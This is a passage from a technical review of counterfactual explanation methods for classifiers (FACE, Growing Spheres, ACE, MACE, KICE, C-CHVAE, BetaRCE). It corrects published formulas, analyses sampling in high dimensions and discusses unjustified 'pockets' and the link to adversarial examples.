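Anyone who programs FACE from the paper will need to correct its pseudo-code and formulas. The pseudo-code removes the edge between two records if they are more than ε apart *and* the conditions function allows the step. It should remove the edge if they are more than ε apart *or* the function forbids the step. As printed, the pseudo-code gives every forbidden step an edge, however long the step is. For example, if the lender ruled out a direct move from x to C, the printed test would create that edge, even at ε = 0.20.

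The pseudo-code also gives missing edges a weight of 0. An implementation must treat this 0 as "no connection", since otherwise the path could go directly between any two unconnected points without adding to its length.

The weight for the k-nearest-neighbour graph appears to lack an exponent. The printed formula estimates the density as r/‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖, with r = k/(N·η_d), whereas the volume of the ball implies r/‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖^d. With ten features (d = 10), doubling the distance between neighbours should divide the estimated density by 1,024, but the printed formula only halves it. Edges through sparse regions therefore get much lower weights than they should.

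Poyiadzi and colleagues credit this weight to Sajama and Orlitsky (2005), *Estimating and Computing Density Based Distance Metrics*. This seems to be a mistake, because Sajama's 2006 dissertation, *Nonparametric methods for learning from data*, which has a chapter based on that paper, derives the weight for a kernel density estimate but not one for nearest neighbours. The weight probably comes from Alamgir and von Luxburg (2012), *Shortest path distance in random k-nearest neighbor graphs*, which Poyiadzi and colleagues cite for background. Alamgir and von Luxburg's formula includes the exponent d, but they proved their result only for functions that increase with density, and −log p decreases. *Learning Distances from Data with Normalizing Flows and Score Matching* (2024) also treats the density between close neighbours as roughly proportional to 1/distance^d.

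The most serious problem is that −log p is negative whenever the density is above 1. The pseudo-code assumes that the density estimate lies between 0 and 1, as a probability would, but a density can exceed 1. For example, if all the records lie in a square with sides of 0.1, the average density in that square is 100.

Dijkstra's algorithm is unreliable when an edge has a negative weight. Suppose the estimated density between x and A were 1.5. The edge would have a weight of −0.061, so each round trip from x to A would lower the path's total weight by 0.12. The trip could be repeated forever, so no path would have the lowest total weight. The algorithm might still return a path, but not necessarily the right one.

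The loan example avoids this only because its densities are invented. Both features run from 0 to 1, so the true density averages 1 over the square and must exceed 1 somewhere unless the customers are spread perfectly evenly.

Changing the units can make all the weights positive, but it can also change which input FACE returns. Suppose the lender measures income and savings from 0 to 100 instead of from 0 to 1, and sets ε to 40 instead of 0.40. Distances become 100 times larger and densities 10,000 times smaller, so a density of 0.6 becomes 0.00006 and one of 0.1 becomes 0.00001. The lowest-weight path to C now has a total weight of 441, and the lowest-weight path to D has 407. FACE therefore returns D, although the customers haven't changed. At such low densities, −log p is large everywhere and proportionally similar in sparse and dense regions, so path length matters more.

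Sajama requires the weight function to stay above zero at every density. The dissertation mentions an alternative from earlier research, α − log p, in which α controls how strongly the path favours dense regions. All the weights are positive if α is larger than the logarithm of the highest density. The user still has to choose α, and if it is very large, density has almost no effect on the path.

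The printed formula for the ε-graph can also produce negative weights. It replaces the density with ε^d/‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖. With two features and ε = 0.50, this ratio exceeds 1 for every edge shorter than 0.25, which makes −log p negative.

### The original experiments

Poyiadzi and colleagues first tried FACE on a toy data set, using a neural network with two hidden layers of ten units each as the classifier. Candidates needed a predicted confidence of at least 0.75 and, in the kernel version, a density of at least 0.001. For each kind of graph, they started with strict settings and then relaxed them.

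| Graph | No counterfactual | "Good" counterfactual | "Bad" counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density estimate | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.50 | ε = 2 |
| ε-graph | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.50 | ε = 1 |
| k nearest neighbours | k = 2, ε = 0.25 | k = 4, ε = 0.35 | k = 10, ε = 0.80 |

The candidates don't depend on ε, so the failures in the kernel version and the ε-graph at 0.25 mean that no chain of short edges reached any candidate. At the loosest settings, the edges were probably long enough to cross sparse regions.

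"Good" and "bad" are Poyiadzi and colleagues' own labels, which they illustrate with plots. They recommend relaxing the settings until a counterfactual appears, which is sensible if done gradually. A user who went straight from ε = 0.25 to ε = 2 would get a bad counterfactual without any warning, and with dozens of features, couldn't easily check it on a plot.

The ε-graph result is hard to reconcile with the printed weight formula. At ε = 0.50, which gave a good counterfactual, the formula gives every edge shorter than 0.25 a negative weight, and a cloud of data points normally contains many such edges. Either the code used a different formula from the paper's, or it ran Dijkstra's algorithm on negative weights, which the algorithm can't handle.

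Poyiadzi and colleagues also ran Wachter and colleagues' method on the toy data and concluded that its counterfactuals clearly lacked the properties they wanted. However, in writing out the method's formula, they attach λ to the distance instead of the prediction error, yet still tell the user to increase λ until the search succeeds. Increasing λ there would pull the counterfactual back towards x. If the code followed the printed formula, the comparison was unfair to the older method.

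The second experiment used the MNIST digits, a neural network and a nearest-neighbour graph with k = 50 to find paths from two images of a zero to an eight. Each path runs through other zeros before it reaches an eight, and Poyiadzi and colleagues describe the transformation as smooth. FACE can only return images from the data set, so none of the images is a noisy hybrid like those that Growing Spheres produced.

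The printed weight formula can't have produced these paths if f was −log p, as in the toy experiment. The images have 784 pixels, and a ball of radius 1 in 784 dimensions has a volume of about 10⁻⁶⁵³. The formula divides by that volume, which makes the estimated density enormous and the weight of every edge negative.

Poyiadzi and colleagues didn't compare FACE quantitatively with another method in either experiment. They report no average distances, densities or success rates, and no tests with users. Although they motivate FACE with loans, mortgages and insurance, they didn't test it on data about people. They left it to future work to determine how well FACE's counterfactuals match the changes that really occur.

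## How close random sampling gets to the nearest counterfactual

With two features, Growing Spheres gets very close to the nearest counterfactual. In the loan example, it might return a point 0.287 from the applicant when the nearest counterfactual is 0.283 away. With as many features as the Mashable articles (58) or the digit images (784), hardly any random draws lie in the direction that leads straight to the boundary, so the first step finds a point much farther away than the nearest counterfactual. The second step can remove nearly all of the extra distance or almost none of it, depending on how many features matter to the classifier near x.

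### The chance that a draw crosses the boundary

Suppose the boundary is flat and its nearest point is a distance γ from x. (This γ is unrelated to the weight in the cost function.) Draw a point at distance r from x in a random direction, and let θ be the angle between that direction and the shortest line to the boundary. The draw advances r·cos θ towards the boundary, so it crosses if cos θ is at least γ/r. The directions that satisfy this condition form a cap on the sphere of radius r. With d features, the cap's share of the sphere's surface is

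P(r) = ½ · I(1 − (γ/r)²; (d − 1)/2, ½),

where I is the regularised incomplete beta function, which most statistical software can compute. The chance is 0 at r = γ and approaches ½ as r grows, because half of all directions lead away from the boundary. With two features, the formula reduces to an angle divided by 180 degrees. At r = 0.3 in the loan example, that angle is 19.5 degrees and the chance is 10.8%.

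The chance of crossing the boundary falls sharply as the number of features d grows, because a random direction's length is spread across all of them. The component towards the boundary is typically about 1/√d of that length, which is 0.71 for two features, 0.13 for 58 and 0.036 for 784. For a draw at r = 1.1γ to cross the boundary, that fraction must be at least 0.91.

| Features | Chance of crossing at r = 1.1γ | Radius that gives one hit per 10,000 draws | Typical distance of the first hit |
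|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14% | 1.00γ | 1.00γ |
| 10 | 0.005% | 1.12γ | 1.07γ |
| 58 | about 10⁻²³ | 2.15γ | 1.83γ |
| 784 | below 10⁻²⁹⁹ | 7.55γ | 5.9γ |

The third column can be checked by hand. When the number of features d is large, a random direction's component toward the boundary is roughly normal with standard deviation 1/√d. One draw in 10,000 exceeds 3.72 standard deviations, which gives a radius of (√58/3.72)γ = 2.05γ for 58 features and (√784/3.72)γ = 7.5γ for 784. Both are close to the exact values.

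Growing Spheres does somewhat better than this because it makes 10,000 draws in every shell, so it has many chances of a hit before it reaches 2.15γ. The last column gives the median distance of the first hit when each shell is γ/300 thick, as it is with η = 0.001 and a boundary 0.3 away. The first step still returns a point 83% farther away than the nearest counterfactual with 58 features, and almost six times as far away with 784. More draws per shell would barely help, because getting within 10% of the nearest counterfactual with 58 features would take something like 10²³ draws.

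*Generalizability vs. Counterfactual Explainability Trade-Off* (Veglianti, Silvestri and colleagues, 2025) derives a similar formula for points spread evenly through the whole region between γ and r. This version has (d + 1)/2 in place of (d − 1)/2 and an extra factor, r^d/(r^d − γ^d), for the volume of the region. With 58 features and r = 2.15γ, it gives nearly the same answer, about 0.8 hits per 10,000 draws.

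Real boundaries are rarely flat. If the boundary curves around x, more directions lead across it, and if it surrounds x at distance γ, every draw beyond γ is a hit. If it curves away from x, the chance of a hit is even lower than the formula gives.

### How much distance the second step wins back

With 58 features, a typical first hit from Growing Spheres is 1.83γ from x, but only about γ of that movement is towards the boundary. The rest is sideways movement that doesn't change the prediction, and it amounts to √(1.83² − 1)γ ≈ 1.53γ, spread over 57 directions at about 0.2γ each. Growing Spheres then has a second step that resets the smallest changes first, which ought to remove this sideways movement and shorten the distance.

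Growing Spheres gets very close to the nearest counterfactual when a single feature decides the prediction near x. In the sampled point, that feature has to change by at least γ, about five times as much as a typical irrelevant one. Growing Spheres resets the 57 irrelevant features, fails to reset the deciding one, and returns a point about 1.04γ away, so the very poor odds in the table do little harm in this case.

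Now suppose that all 58 features count equally. The nearest counterfactual changes each of them by only γ/√58 = 0.13γ, which is less than the random sideways movement in each feature. A reset is likely to remove useful movement too, so the prediction soon flips back and the search stops. The resets that succeed barely shorten the distance, because they cancel the smallest changes. In a random direction, the smaller half of the changes makes up only about 7% of the squared distance, so cancelling all of them would shorten the distance by less than 4%.

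In between, the relevant and irrelevant changes overlap in size. If nine features matter equally, each has to change by about 0.33γ on average, but some will change by much less and some irrelevant features by more. The second step can then stop while many irrelevant changes remain.

The original experiments look more like the favourable case, since most explanations for the Mashable articles changed nine features or fewer. The results from Ignatiev and colleagues fit the same pattern, because explanations changed far fewer features for ensembles of decision trees than for neural networks. A decision tree tests one feature at a time, so its boundary is made of flat pieces that each depend on a single feature, whereas a neural network mixes its inputs. Ignatiev and colleagues ran the original code with 2,000 draws per shell, and it found a valid counterfactual for every tree prediction and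 for 3,692 of the 3,755 network predictions. They counted changed features but did not compare the straight-line distances with the true minimum.

### Filling a shell evenly

The uniform distances that Laugel and colleagues draw crowd the points towards a shell's inner edge. The correction follows from the volume inside radius r, which grows in proportion to r^d. In a shell with inner radius a₀ and outer radius a₁, the share of the volume that lies within r is

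u = (r^d − a₀^d) / (a₁^d − a₀^d).

For an even spread, u should be uniform between 0 and 1. Solving for r gives the correct way to draw the distance:

r = (a₀^d + u(a₁^d − a₀^d))^(1/d).

In a shell between radii 0.2 and 0.3 with 58 features, half the volume lies beyond 0.296, but the original method puts only about 4% of its draws there. In the thin shells of the original experiments, the draws are much closer to uniform. Between 0.300 and 0.301, they are about 21% denser at the inner edge than at the outer edge.

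The error may also help the search a little, because it puts more draws in the inner part of a shell, where any counterfactuals are closer to x, although fewer of the draws there will cross the boundary. The error matters most in the starting ball, which has an inner radius of 0. Half of the draws land within η/2 of x, where there is almost no volume, so the check that the ball contains no counterfactuals is weaker than 10,000 draws would suggest.

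### The number of queries

With η = 0.001 and n = 10,000, a boundary 0.3 away is 300 shells out, so Growing Spheres makes about 3 million queries before it can find a counterfactual. If the boundary is flat, it typically finds the first one after about 5.5 million queries with 58 features and about 18 million with 784.

At 3 million queries each, the 11,893 Mashable explanations would have taken about 36 billion queries. Either most of the articles were much closer to the boundary than 0.3, or the code used coarser settings than the paper reports.

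Coarser settings would have been sensible. With 58 features and η = 0.01, the first hit typically comes after about 600,000 queries, at 2.0γ instead of 1.83γ. The search then uses a ninth as many queries and finds a point 9% farther away, a difference the second step may remove.

ACE, the method that Guerrero and Rojas propose, uses the results of earlier queries to choose the next one. It fits a Gaussian process to those results to estimate the probability of each class at untried points and the uncertainty of each estimate. ACE then queries the point with the greatest expected improvement in an objective that combines distance from x with distance from the 50% line. The objective also penalises changing many features and rules out outliers, so ACE doesn't search purely for the nearest point.

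Guerrero and Rojas illustrate the trade-off on "two moons", a toy data set of two interlocking crescents. ACE used 14 queries, compared with 501 for Growing Spheres. ACE's counterfactual was 0.68 from the original input, 15% farther than Growing Spheres' 0.592, but ACE changed only one of the two features.

They then compared the methods on eight real data sets, with a random forest as the classifier. ACE averaged between 54 and 78 queries per explanation. On the four data sets with only numerical features, Growing Spheres averaged between about 3,000 and 139,000 queries.

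The distances are harder to interpret. For each of these four data sets, Guerrero and Rojas explained two fixed inputs 100 times each, and Growing Spheres found a nearer counterfactual than ACE on average for all eight inputs. They call this advantage slight, but their figures include distances of 5.51 against ACE's 34.09 on diabetes data and 27.73 against 627 on software-defect data. In a second test, they explained 100 different inputs per data set and divided each feature by its standard deviation. ACE found nearer counterfactuals on three of the four data sets, with distances of 2.46 against 3.2 for Growing Spheres on the diabetes data and 4.05 against 9.59 on the software data.

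The inputs differ between the two tests, but the units probably explain much of the reversal. Guerrero and Rojas used the version of Growing Spheres in the CARLA library, and their figures suggest that it searched in raw units and skipped the second step. Its ℓ1 distance was 2.3 times its ℓ2 distance on the diabetes data, which has 8 features, and 3.7 times on the software data, which has 21. These are about the average ratios for random directions in 8 and 21 features. If the second step had cut the changes to four features, the ratio could not have exceeded 2. If the search had scaled the features first, the changes in raw units would have been very uneven and the ratio lower.

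*Improving Decision Sparsity* (2024) reports that CARLA's version of Growing Spheres changed 14 features in every explanation on an income data set and 23 in every explanation on a credit data set, as one would expect if it changes every feature it is allowed to. Benchmarks that use this version therefore seem to measure only the first step of Growing Spheres, without the second.

ACE's most striking result is on the digit images, where it turned an 8 into a 9 after 59 queries despite the 784 features. However, for data with so many features, ACE picks its starting point from a compressed version of the data set, so it uses information about what real digits look like. Laugel and colleagues assume a user who has no other images. The result also comes from a single image, and the comparison was with a different method.

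### Solvers that can prove a point is nearest

A user with full access to the model doesn't need to sample. *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions* (Karimi, Barthe and colleagues, 2019) introduced MACE, which translates the classifier into a logical formula. It then uses a solver, a program that decides whether a formula can be true, to check whether any input within a distance δ of x gets a different prediction. MACE tries a smaller δ if such an input exists and a larger one if not.

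MACE scales distances to run from 0 to 1, and each call to the solver halves the range in which the minimum distance can lie. Ten calls locate it to within 0.001, and 17 to within 0.00001. MACE returns a counterfactual and a proven lower bound, a distance within which no counterfactual exists. Random sampling can't provide such a bound.

MACE is "model-agnostic" in the sense that it can handle many kinds of model, such as trees, forests and neural networks, as long as someone can write the model out as a program. It doesn't work on a black box. It can also be slow. On the Adult income data, its most precise search under ℓ1 distance took more than 12 hours on average for a neural network with two layers of ten units, but under 7 seconds for logistic regression.

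Karimi and colleagues compared MACE with a search for the nearest existing record that gets a different prediction, but they did not test Growing Spheres. For a random forest on the Adult data, MACE's counterfactuals were on average 82% closer under ℓ1 distance. On COMPAS, a data set about reoffending, they were only 6% closer. COMPAS has just five features, most of them categorical, so the real records probably cover most of the possible combinations. Restricting the search to real records can therefore add a lot of distance or very little, depending on how much of the feature space the data cover.

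### How scaling moves the nearest point

Even with an exact solver, the nearest counterfactual depends on the distance measure. On the Adult data, Karimi and colleagues found that the nearest counterfactual for a random forest changed the person's age in 13% of cases under ℓ0, 20% under ℓ1 and 84% under ℓ∞, which counts only the largest single change.

Rescaling one feature can have just as large an effect. In the loan example, the nearest counterfactual raises income and savings by 0.20 each. Suppose the lender gains a customer with twice the previous maximum savings, and rescales savings to run from 0 to 1 again. Everyone else's savings now fit into the lower half of the scale, so a given change in savings counts half as much as before. In the old units, the squared distance becomes a² + (b/2)², where a is the rise in income, b is the rise in savings, and a + b must still be 0.40.

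| Weight of a change in savings | Rise in income | Rise in savings | Nearest counterfactual, in the old units |
|---|---|---|---|
| half | 0.08 | 0.32 | (0.38, 0.62) |
| equal to income | 0.20 | 0.20 | (0.50, 0.50) |
| double | 0.32 | 0.08 | (0.62, 0.38) |

Because of one rich customer, the applicant should now raise her savings by four times as much as she raises her income, even though neither she nor the lender's rule has changed. The effect is this strong because the ratio between the two changes depends on the square of the scaling factor. Growing Spheres requires scaling all features to the same range, but this doesn't solve the problem, because the range depends on the most extreme customers.

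Jeyasothy, Laugel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Prior Knowledge in Post-hoc Explanations*, put this sensitivity to use. They imagine a patient at risk of diabetes who wouldn't understand advice about grams of blood sugar per litre but would understand advice to run for longer and lose 2 kg. Their method, KICE, takes a list of the features that the user knows and adds a penalty for changing any others:

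cost = ‖x − e‖² + λ · (the squared distance along the unfamiliar features).

Points of equal cost now form an ellipse instead of a sphere. Along the unfamiliar features, its radius is smaller by a factor of √(1 + λ). KICE samples outwards in elliptical shells, so it reaches changes in familiar features sooner. Multiplying every unfamiliar feature by √(1 + λ) and searching in spherical shells would have the same effect.

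On breast cancer data with λ = 6, the average squared distance rose from 8.82 with Growing Spheres to 10.74 with KICE, while the squared change in unfamiliar features fell from 7.27 to 1.25. Forbidding changes to unfamiliar features raised the squared distance to 22.42 and left 11% of the cases without a counterfactual. KICE's soft penalty seems the better compromise, although Jeyasothy and colleagues tested it without users, treating the features in a small decision tree as the ones a user would know.

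KICE's formula for drawing distances, like the one in Laugel's thesis, can put points beyond the shell, so anyone who implements KICE should also replace that formula.

### Categorical features

A random direction makes little sense for a feature such as marital status. If 0 stands for single and 1 for married, a draw might be 0.37, which corresponds to neither. Laugel and colleagues avoided the problem by testing their method only on numerical features, and KICE is also designed for continuous data.

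The CARLA version of Growing Spheres samples numerical features in shells but sets each binary feature by a coin toss (a Bernoulli draw), so the shell's radius doesn't limit the total distance. With 20 binary features and a fair coin, a draw flips ten of them on average, however small the shell is. Only 21 of the 1,048,576 combinations flip at most one feature, so a batch of 1,000 draws has about a 2% chance of including any of them.

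Guerrero and Rojas found that random sampling can return counterfactuals far from the nearest one, or fail to find any. On data about contraceptive choice and nursery applications, where most features are categorical, ACE nearly always found a counterfactual one step away in a single feature. For the same inputs, CARLA's version returned counterfactuals between 3.3 and 4.2 away. On tic-tac-toe boards, which have nine categorical features, CARLA's version succeeded in 11% of runs for one board and in none for another, even after a million queries. ACE needed fewer than 70 queries for either board.

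MACE avoids coin tosses by defining a distance for categories. It measures a numerical change as a fraction of that feature's range and counts any change of category as 1. This is still a choice of scale, and a drastic one, because under ℓ1 distance a change from married to divorced counts as much as the age difference between the youngest and oldest people in the data.

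## Whether the nearest counterfactual is an artefact of one classifier

Even an exact search for the nearest counterfactual can return a point where the training data don't support the classifier's prediction. A classifier makes predictions even where it has no training data, so it can predict "approved" in a small pocket surrounded by "refused", although no approved customer has ever fallen in that pocket.

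Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) raised this objection in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability* against several methods, including their own Growing Spheres. They trained a random forest and a support vector machine on two features of the iris data, a standard set of flower measurements. Both classified 78% of the test data correctly, but both had regions unsupported by training data. The forest had a small isolated square inside another class's region, and the support vector machine had a patch in a far corner. Laugel and colleagues compared relying on such a region to giving a physician an explanation that rests on no existing medical case.

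In the loan example, suppose the lender replaces its rule with a forest that makes the same decisions, except that it also approves applicants in one small square, where income is between 0.38 and 0.42 and savings are between 0.28 and 0.32. No customer has those values. The applicant at (0.30, 0.30) is now 0.08 from an approval instead of 0.283. Growing Spheres would find the square and return a counterfactual in which her income is about 0.08 higher and her savings are unchanged.

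### Justified counterfactuals

Laugel and colleagues call a counterfactual e justified if the classifier puts it in the same class as a correctly classified training point a, and a path connects the two without leaving that class.

Nobody can query a black box at every point of a continuous path, so an ε-chain is used as an approximation. The chain is a finite sequence of inputs from e to a, each less than ε from the next and all with the same prediction. Its intermediate inputs can be synthetic, whereas every step in FACE's graph ends at a real record.

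Whether the counterfactual is justified depends on ε. The forest's pocket is about 0.18 from the main approved region at the closest point. With ε = 0.05, no chain can leave the pocket, so the counterfactual is unjustified. Raising ε to 0.20 lets a chain cross the gap, and the same counterfactual becomes justified.

A justified counterfactual can still be far from any real case. Under the lender's original rule, all approved inputs form one connected region, so a single correctly approved customer justifies all of them, including an input with the maximum income and no savings. FACE's counterfactuals are justified almost automatically, because a returned record that is a correctly classified training point serves as its own justification.

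Laugel and colleagues look for chains with DBSCAN, an algorithm that clusters points by density. Its two settings are a radius ε and minPts, the number of points that must lie within ε of a point before a cluster can grow from it. This count includes the point itself, so with minPts = 2 one neighbour is enough. Two sampled points are then in the same cluster exactly when a chain of sampled points connects them in steps no longer than ε.

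### A test for pockets near an input

The Local Risk Assessment looks for unjustified counterfactuals around an input x. It needs the training data, so it is a diagnostic for researchers and developers, but the user of a black box could not run it.

1. Find a₀, the closest training point to x that the classifier correctly puts in another class. Take the ball around x that reaches as far as a₀. There is no need to look further, because a₀ is itself a justified counterfactual.
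2. Draw many random points in the ball, query the classifier, and keep those it puts in the same class as a₀.
3. Add a₀ to these points and set ε to the largest distance from any of them to its nearest neighbour.
4. Run DBSCAN. The points in a₀'s cluster are justified.
5. The other clusters may connect to a training point outside the ball. Draw points in the shell between a₀ and the next closest training point of that class, a₁, and see which clusters grow or join up. Repeat with further training points until each original cluster is either justified or has stopped growing. Any cluster still unconnected when the training points run out also counts as unjustified.
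6. Report whether any unjustified points remain (S = 1 if so, 0 if not) and their share of all the counterfactuals in the original ball (R).

In the loan example, suppose D repaid the loan, so the forest was right to approve it. D is the closest approved customer, and the ball has a radius of 0.354. The pocket makes up about 7% of the approved area in this ball, so S = 1 and R is about 0.07.

The test's results depend on which points it samples. One stray point can make ε so large that all the clusters merge, so Laugel averages ten runs per input. The sampling procedure in the thesis also uses the faulty distance formula described earlier, which is harmless for the first ball but not for the later shells. If the code used this formula too, some connected regions may have seemed to stop growing, which would exaggerate the risk.

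The test becomes hard to trust when there are many features. Among 10,000 random points in a 58-dimensional ball, a point's nearest neighbour is typically about as far away as the ball's radius. Chains with steps that long can jump over real gaps, and sparse sampling can also break real connections. The 2019 paper presents the test as a method for low-dimensional data, but the thesis also applies it to the Mashable articles.

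The thesis reports results for six data sets and five kinds of classifier. With a random forest, between 21% and 93% of test inputs had at least one unjustified counterfactual in the ball, depending on the data set. The range was 5% to 93% for XGBoost (another ensemble of trees), 0% to 76% for support vector machines, and 0% to 57% for naive Bayes (a simple probabilistic classifier). The same pocket can lie near many inputs, so a figure of 93% doesn't mean that there were many pockets.

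Some classifiers can't have unjustified pockets. Logistic regression divides the inputs into two connected regions, and when a classifier copies the label of the nearest training point, that point always justifies the prediction.

Overfitting is part of the cause of these pockets. In one example with a forest of three trees, limiting the trees to a depth of 10 instead of 14 connected a pocket to the rest of its class. But the nearest-point classifier overfits heavily and has no pockets, so overfitting can't be the whole explanation.

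### How often existing methods land in a pocket

A second test, Vulnerability Evaluation, checks the counterfactual that a method returns. It samples around the counterfactual, out to the nearest correctly classified training point of the same class, and uses DBSCAN to look for a chain between them. If it finds none, it widens the search to further training points, as before.

Laugel compared three methods on random forests. HCLS climbs towards the input that the classifier assigns to the desired class most confidently, within a distance limit. LORE-I fits a decision tree to samples around x and looks for a few changes that lead to another class. Laugel used only the first step of Growing Spheres, because resetting features could move the counterfactual into a different region.

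The first column of figures below covers all test inputs. The others cover only inputs with R of at least 0.25.

| Data set | Inputs with a pocket nearby | Unjustified: Growing Spheres | Unjustified: HCLS | Unjustified: LORE-I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-moons (artificial) | 37% | 33% | 17% | 17% |
| Boston housing | 63% | 16% | 14% | 0% |
| German credit | 93% | 41% | 35% | 0% |
| Mashable articles | 85% | 70% | 54% | 23% |
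| Reoffending | 81% | 30% | 9% | 2% |

Growing Spheres had the highest share of unjustified counterfactuals on every data set. Its counterfactuals were also the closest to the input, at an average distance of 0.90, compared with 1.38 for HCLS and 1.46 for LORE-I. A method that searches farther from the input is more likely to get past the pockets. HCLS searches for high-confidence counterfactuals and still returned many unjustified ones, so high confidence was not a reliable safeguard.

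The figure for Growing Spheres on the reoffending data is uncertain because the 2019 paper gives 6% instead of 30%, although the two works agree on half-moons and Boston housing. The 2019 paper also reports 37% for the iris data and 7% for a support vector machine on Boston housing.

None of these figures is an overall failure rate, because the test leaves out inputs with a small R. R measures how much of the ball the pocket fills, but a search for the nearest point can end in a small pocket if it is close enough. The test would exclude the loan applicant, whose R is 0.07, yet Growing Spheres would almost always give her a counterfactual in the pocket.

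In a smaller example from the companion workshop paper, Laugel and colleagues trained a support vector machine on the two-feature iris data with its penalty setting, C, at 50. The classifier formed two small pockets, and both HCLS and Growing Spheres returned counterfactuals in one of them. Over the whole problem, 17.8% of the counterfactuals were unconnected to real data, but Laugel and colleagues don't say which method produced them, so the figure can't be attributed to Growing Spheres alone. They attribute the pockets to strong regularisation, but a high C weakens regularisation in this kind of classifier and lets the boundary follow the training data more closely.

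### Whether a pocket makes the explanation wrong

The forest does approve applicants in the pocket, so the counterfactual describes the forest's behaviour correctly. An auditor would want to know about the pocket, which ordinary test data would probably not reveal. Laugel's thesis suggests that methods like Growing Spheres may be most useful for finding such weaknesses in a model.

The counterfactual near (0.38, 0.30) changes only income, so an auditor could wrongly conclude that savings don't matter. The forest weighs income and savings equally almost everywhere else. To find out whether the pattern is local or general, the auditor would need to query more points around the counterfactual.

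The objection is much more serious for the applicant, who might get a loan that she can't repay. If the lender retrains the forest before she raises her income, the pocket may also disappear and the lender may refuse her again.

### The link with adversarial examples

The search for a nearest counterfactual is mathematically close to an adversarial attack on a classifier. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, call counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples formally equivalent, and argue that they differ in what the changes mean. For example, a loan applicant can make sense of a change in income, but someone looking at a photograph would find no meaning in a change to scattered pixels.

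Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, work out the connection for the method of Wachter and colleagues. They assume that near x the classifier's score is linear, f(x) = w·x + b, and minimise

(f(x + δ) − s)² + λ‖δ‖²,

where δ is the change, s is the target score and λ is now the weight on distance. Setting the derivative to zero gives

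δ = (s − f(x)) · w / (‖w‖² + λ).

The best change therefore points straight at the boundary. DeepFool, an attack on image classifiers, takes the step −f(x) · w / ‖w‖². When s = 0, this step differs from the best change only in lacking the λ in the denominator. The paper gives a positive λ at which the two coincide, but under its own formula they coincide only as λ approaches zero.

In the loan example, the score is income + savings − 1, so f(x) = −0.40, w = (1, 1) and ‖w‖² = 2. DeepFool would raise income and savings by 0.20 each, to (0.50, 0.50), the nearest counterfactual under the original rule.

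Growing Spheres uses no gradient, so the proof doesn't cover it, but its first step, like DeepFool, searches for the smallest ℓ2 change that flips the prediction. The equivalence also depends on the distance measure. The formula above uses squared ℓ2 distance, not the scaled ℓ1 distance that Wachter and colleagues preferred.

Requiring a justified counterfactual doesn't rule out adversarial examples. Laugel attacked a neural network trained on the MNIST digits and produced 1,000 altered images that the network misclassified. For each one, he drew a straight line to the nearest training image that the network correctly put in the predicted class, and queried 10,000 points along it. The prediction was the same at every point along each line, so all 1,000 images were justified. But they were almost indistinguishable from the originals and would be useless as explanations.

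### Growing shells in a learned space

*Learning Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Tabular Data* (Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci, 2020) introduces C-CHVAE, which searches in shells as Growing Spheres does, but in a space learned from data. It first trains a variational autoencoder, which consists of two neural networks. An encoder compresses each record into a short list of numbers, called its latent code, and a decoder turns a code back into a record. Because the decoder has learned from real records, small changes to a code should produce records that resemble real ones.

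The search then works as follows:

1. Encode x to get its latent code.
2. Draw random codes in a shell around that code.
3. Decode each one into a candidate record and query the classifier.
4. If no prediction changes, move the shell outwards. If some do, return the candidate whose code is closest to that of x.

If the search leaves the range of codes found in the training data, it reports that no counterfactual fits the data. Features the person can't change, such as age, stay fixed, and the networks use them as inputs when encoding and decoding the other features. The decoder can also produce categories and whole numbers, so C-CHVAE avoids the difficulty Growing Spheres has with marital status.

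In an artificial example, the data form three clusters, and the classifier approves any input whose second feature is above 6. For inputs in the lower-right cluster, Growing Spheres moves straight up to a region with no data, while most of C-CHVAE's counterfactuals lie in populated regions. The approved inputs form one connected region, so Growing Spheres' counterfactuals there are justified even though there are no data around them.

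C-CHVAE is a compromise between the two approaches. Like FACE, it needs a data set, but it can return a record that isn't in that set. Its shells are defined by distance between the autoencoder's codes, which can differ from the distance between the records. The realism of its counterfactuals depends on how well the autoencoder has learned the data. Pawelczyk and colleagues found in their tests on credit data that its counterfactuals fitted the data better but were harder to reach.

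The later paper on adversarial examples proves that even C-CHVAE has the same objective as an existing attack that searches a learned space for "natural" adversarial examples, provided that no features are fixed and both methods use the same networks.

### Whether the answer survives a change of model

A counterfactual outside a pocket can also be fragile. Under the lender's original rule, the applicant's nearest counterfactual is (0.50, 0.50), which has a sum of exactly 1. If the lender raises its threshold to 1.01, that point no longer gets the loan, but record C, with a sum of 1.10, still does.

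In *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity*, Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2020) tested how often counterfactuals for one model also work for another that is about equally accurate. They used two credit data sets, Give Me Some Credit and HELOC, and compared linear models and random forests whose error rates were within five percentage points of each other. Some tests changed only a model's settings, and others switched from one kind of model to the other. The autoencoder method's counterfactuals worked for the second model more often than those of Growing Spheres in every test except the switch from forests to linear models on HELOC.

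The autoencoder's counterfactuals also required larger changes, measured in population percentiles. Pawelczyk and colleagues derive a theoretical limit: a perfect generative model's counterfactual would be at most twice as far away as the nearest one. This limit can't hold for every classifier, because the boundary can pass right beside x while the nearest approved region that contains data is far away.

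One of their examples shows how a more distant counterfactual can be more coherent. An applicant had been 30 to 59 days late with a payment three times and more than 90 days late four times. Growing Spheres changed these figures to 2.77 and 4.08 and gave her −0.13 property loans. The autoencoder method set both late-payment counts to zero and barely changed anything else, but nobody can erase past late payments. Growing Spheres changed all eight features it was allowed to change, so the comparison probably left out its second step.

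*Counterfactual Explanations with Probabilistic Guarantees on Their Robustness to Model Change* (Stępka, Stefanowski and Lango, 2024) uses shell sampling to repair fragile counterfactuals. Its method, BetaRCE, starts with a counterfactual from any other method. The user describes the expected model changes, such as new training data or a different network size, and BetaRCE trains a set of models with those kinds of changes. It then grows shells around the counterfactual rather than around x, until it finds a point that the current model and enough of the retrained models put in the desired class.

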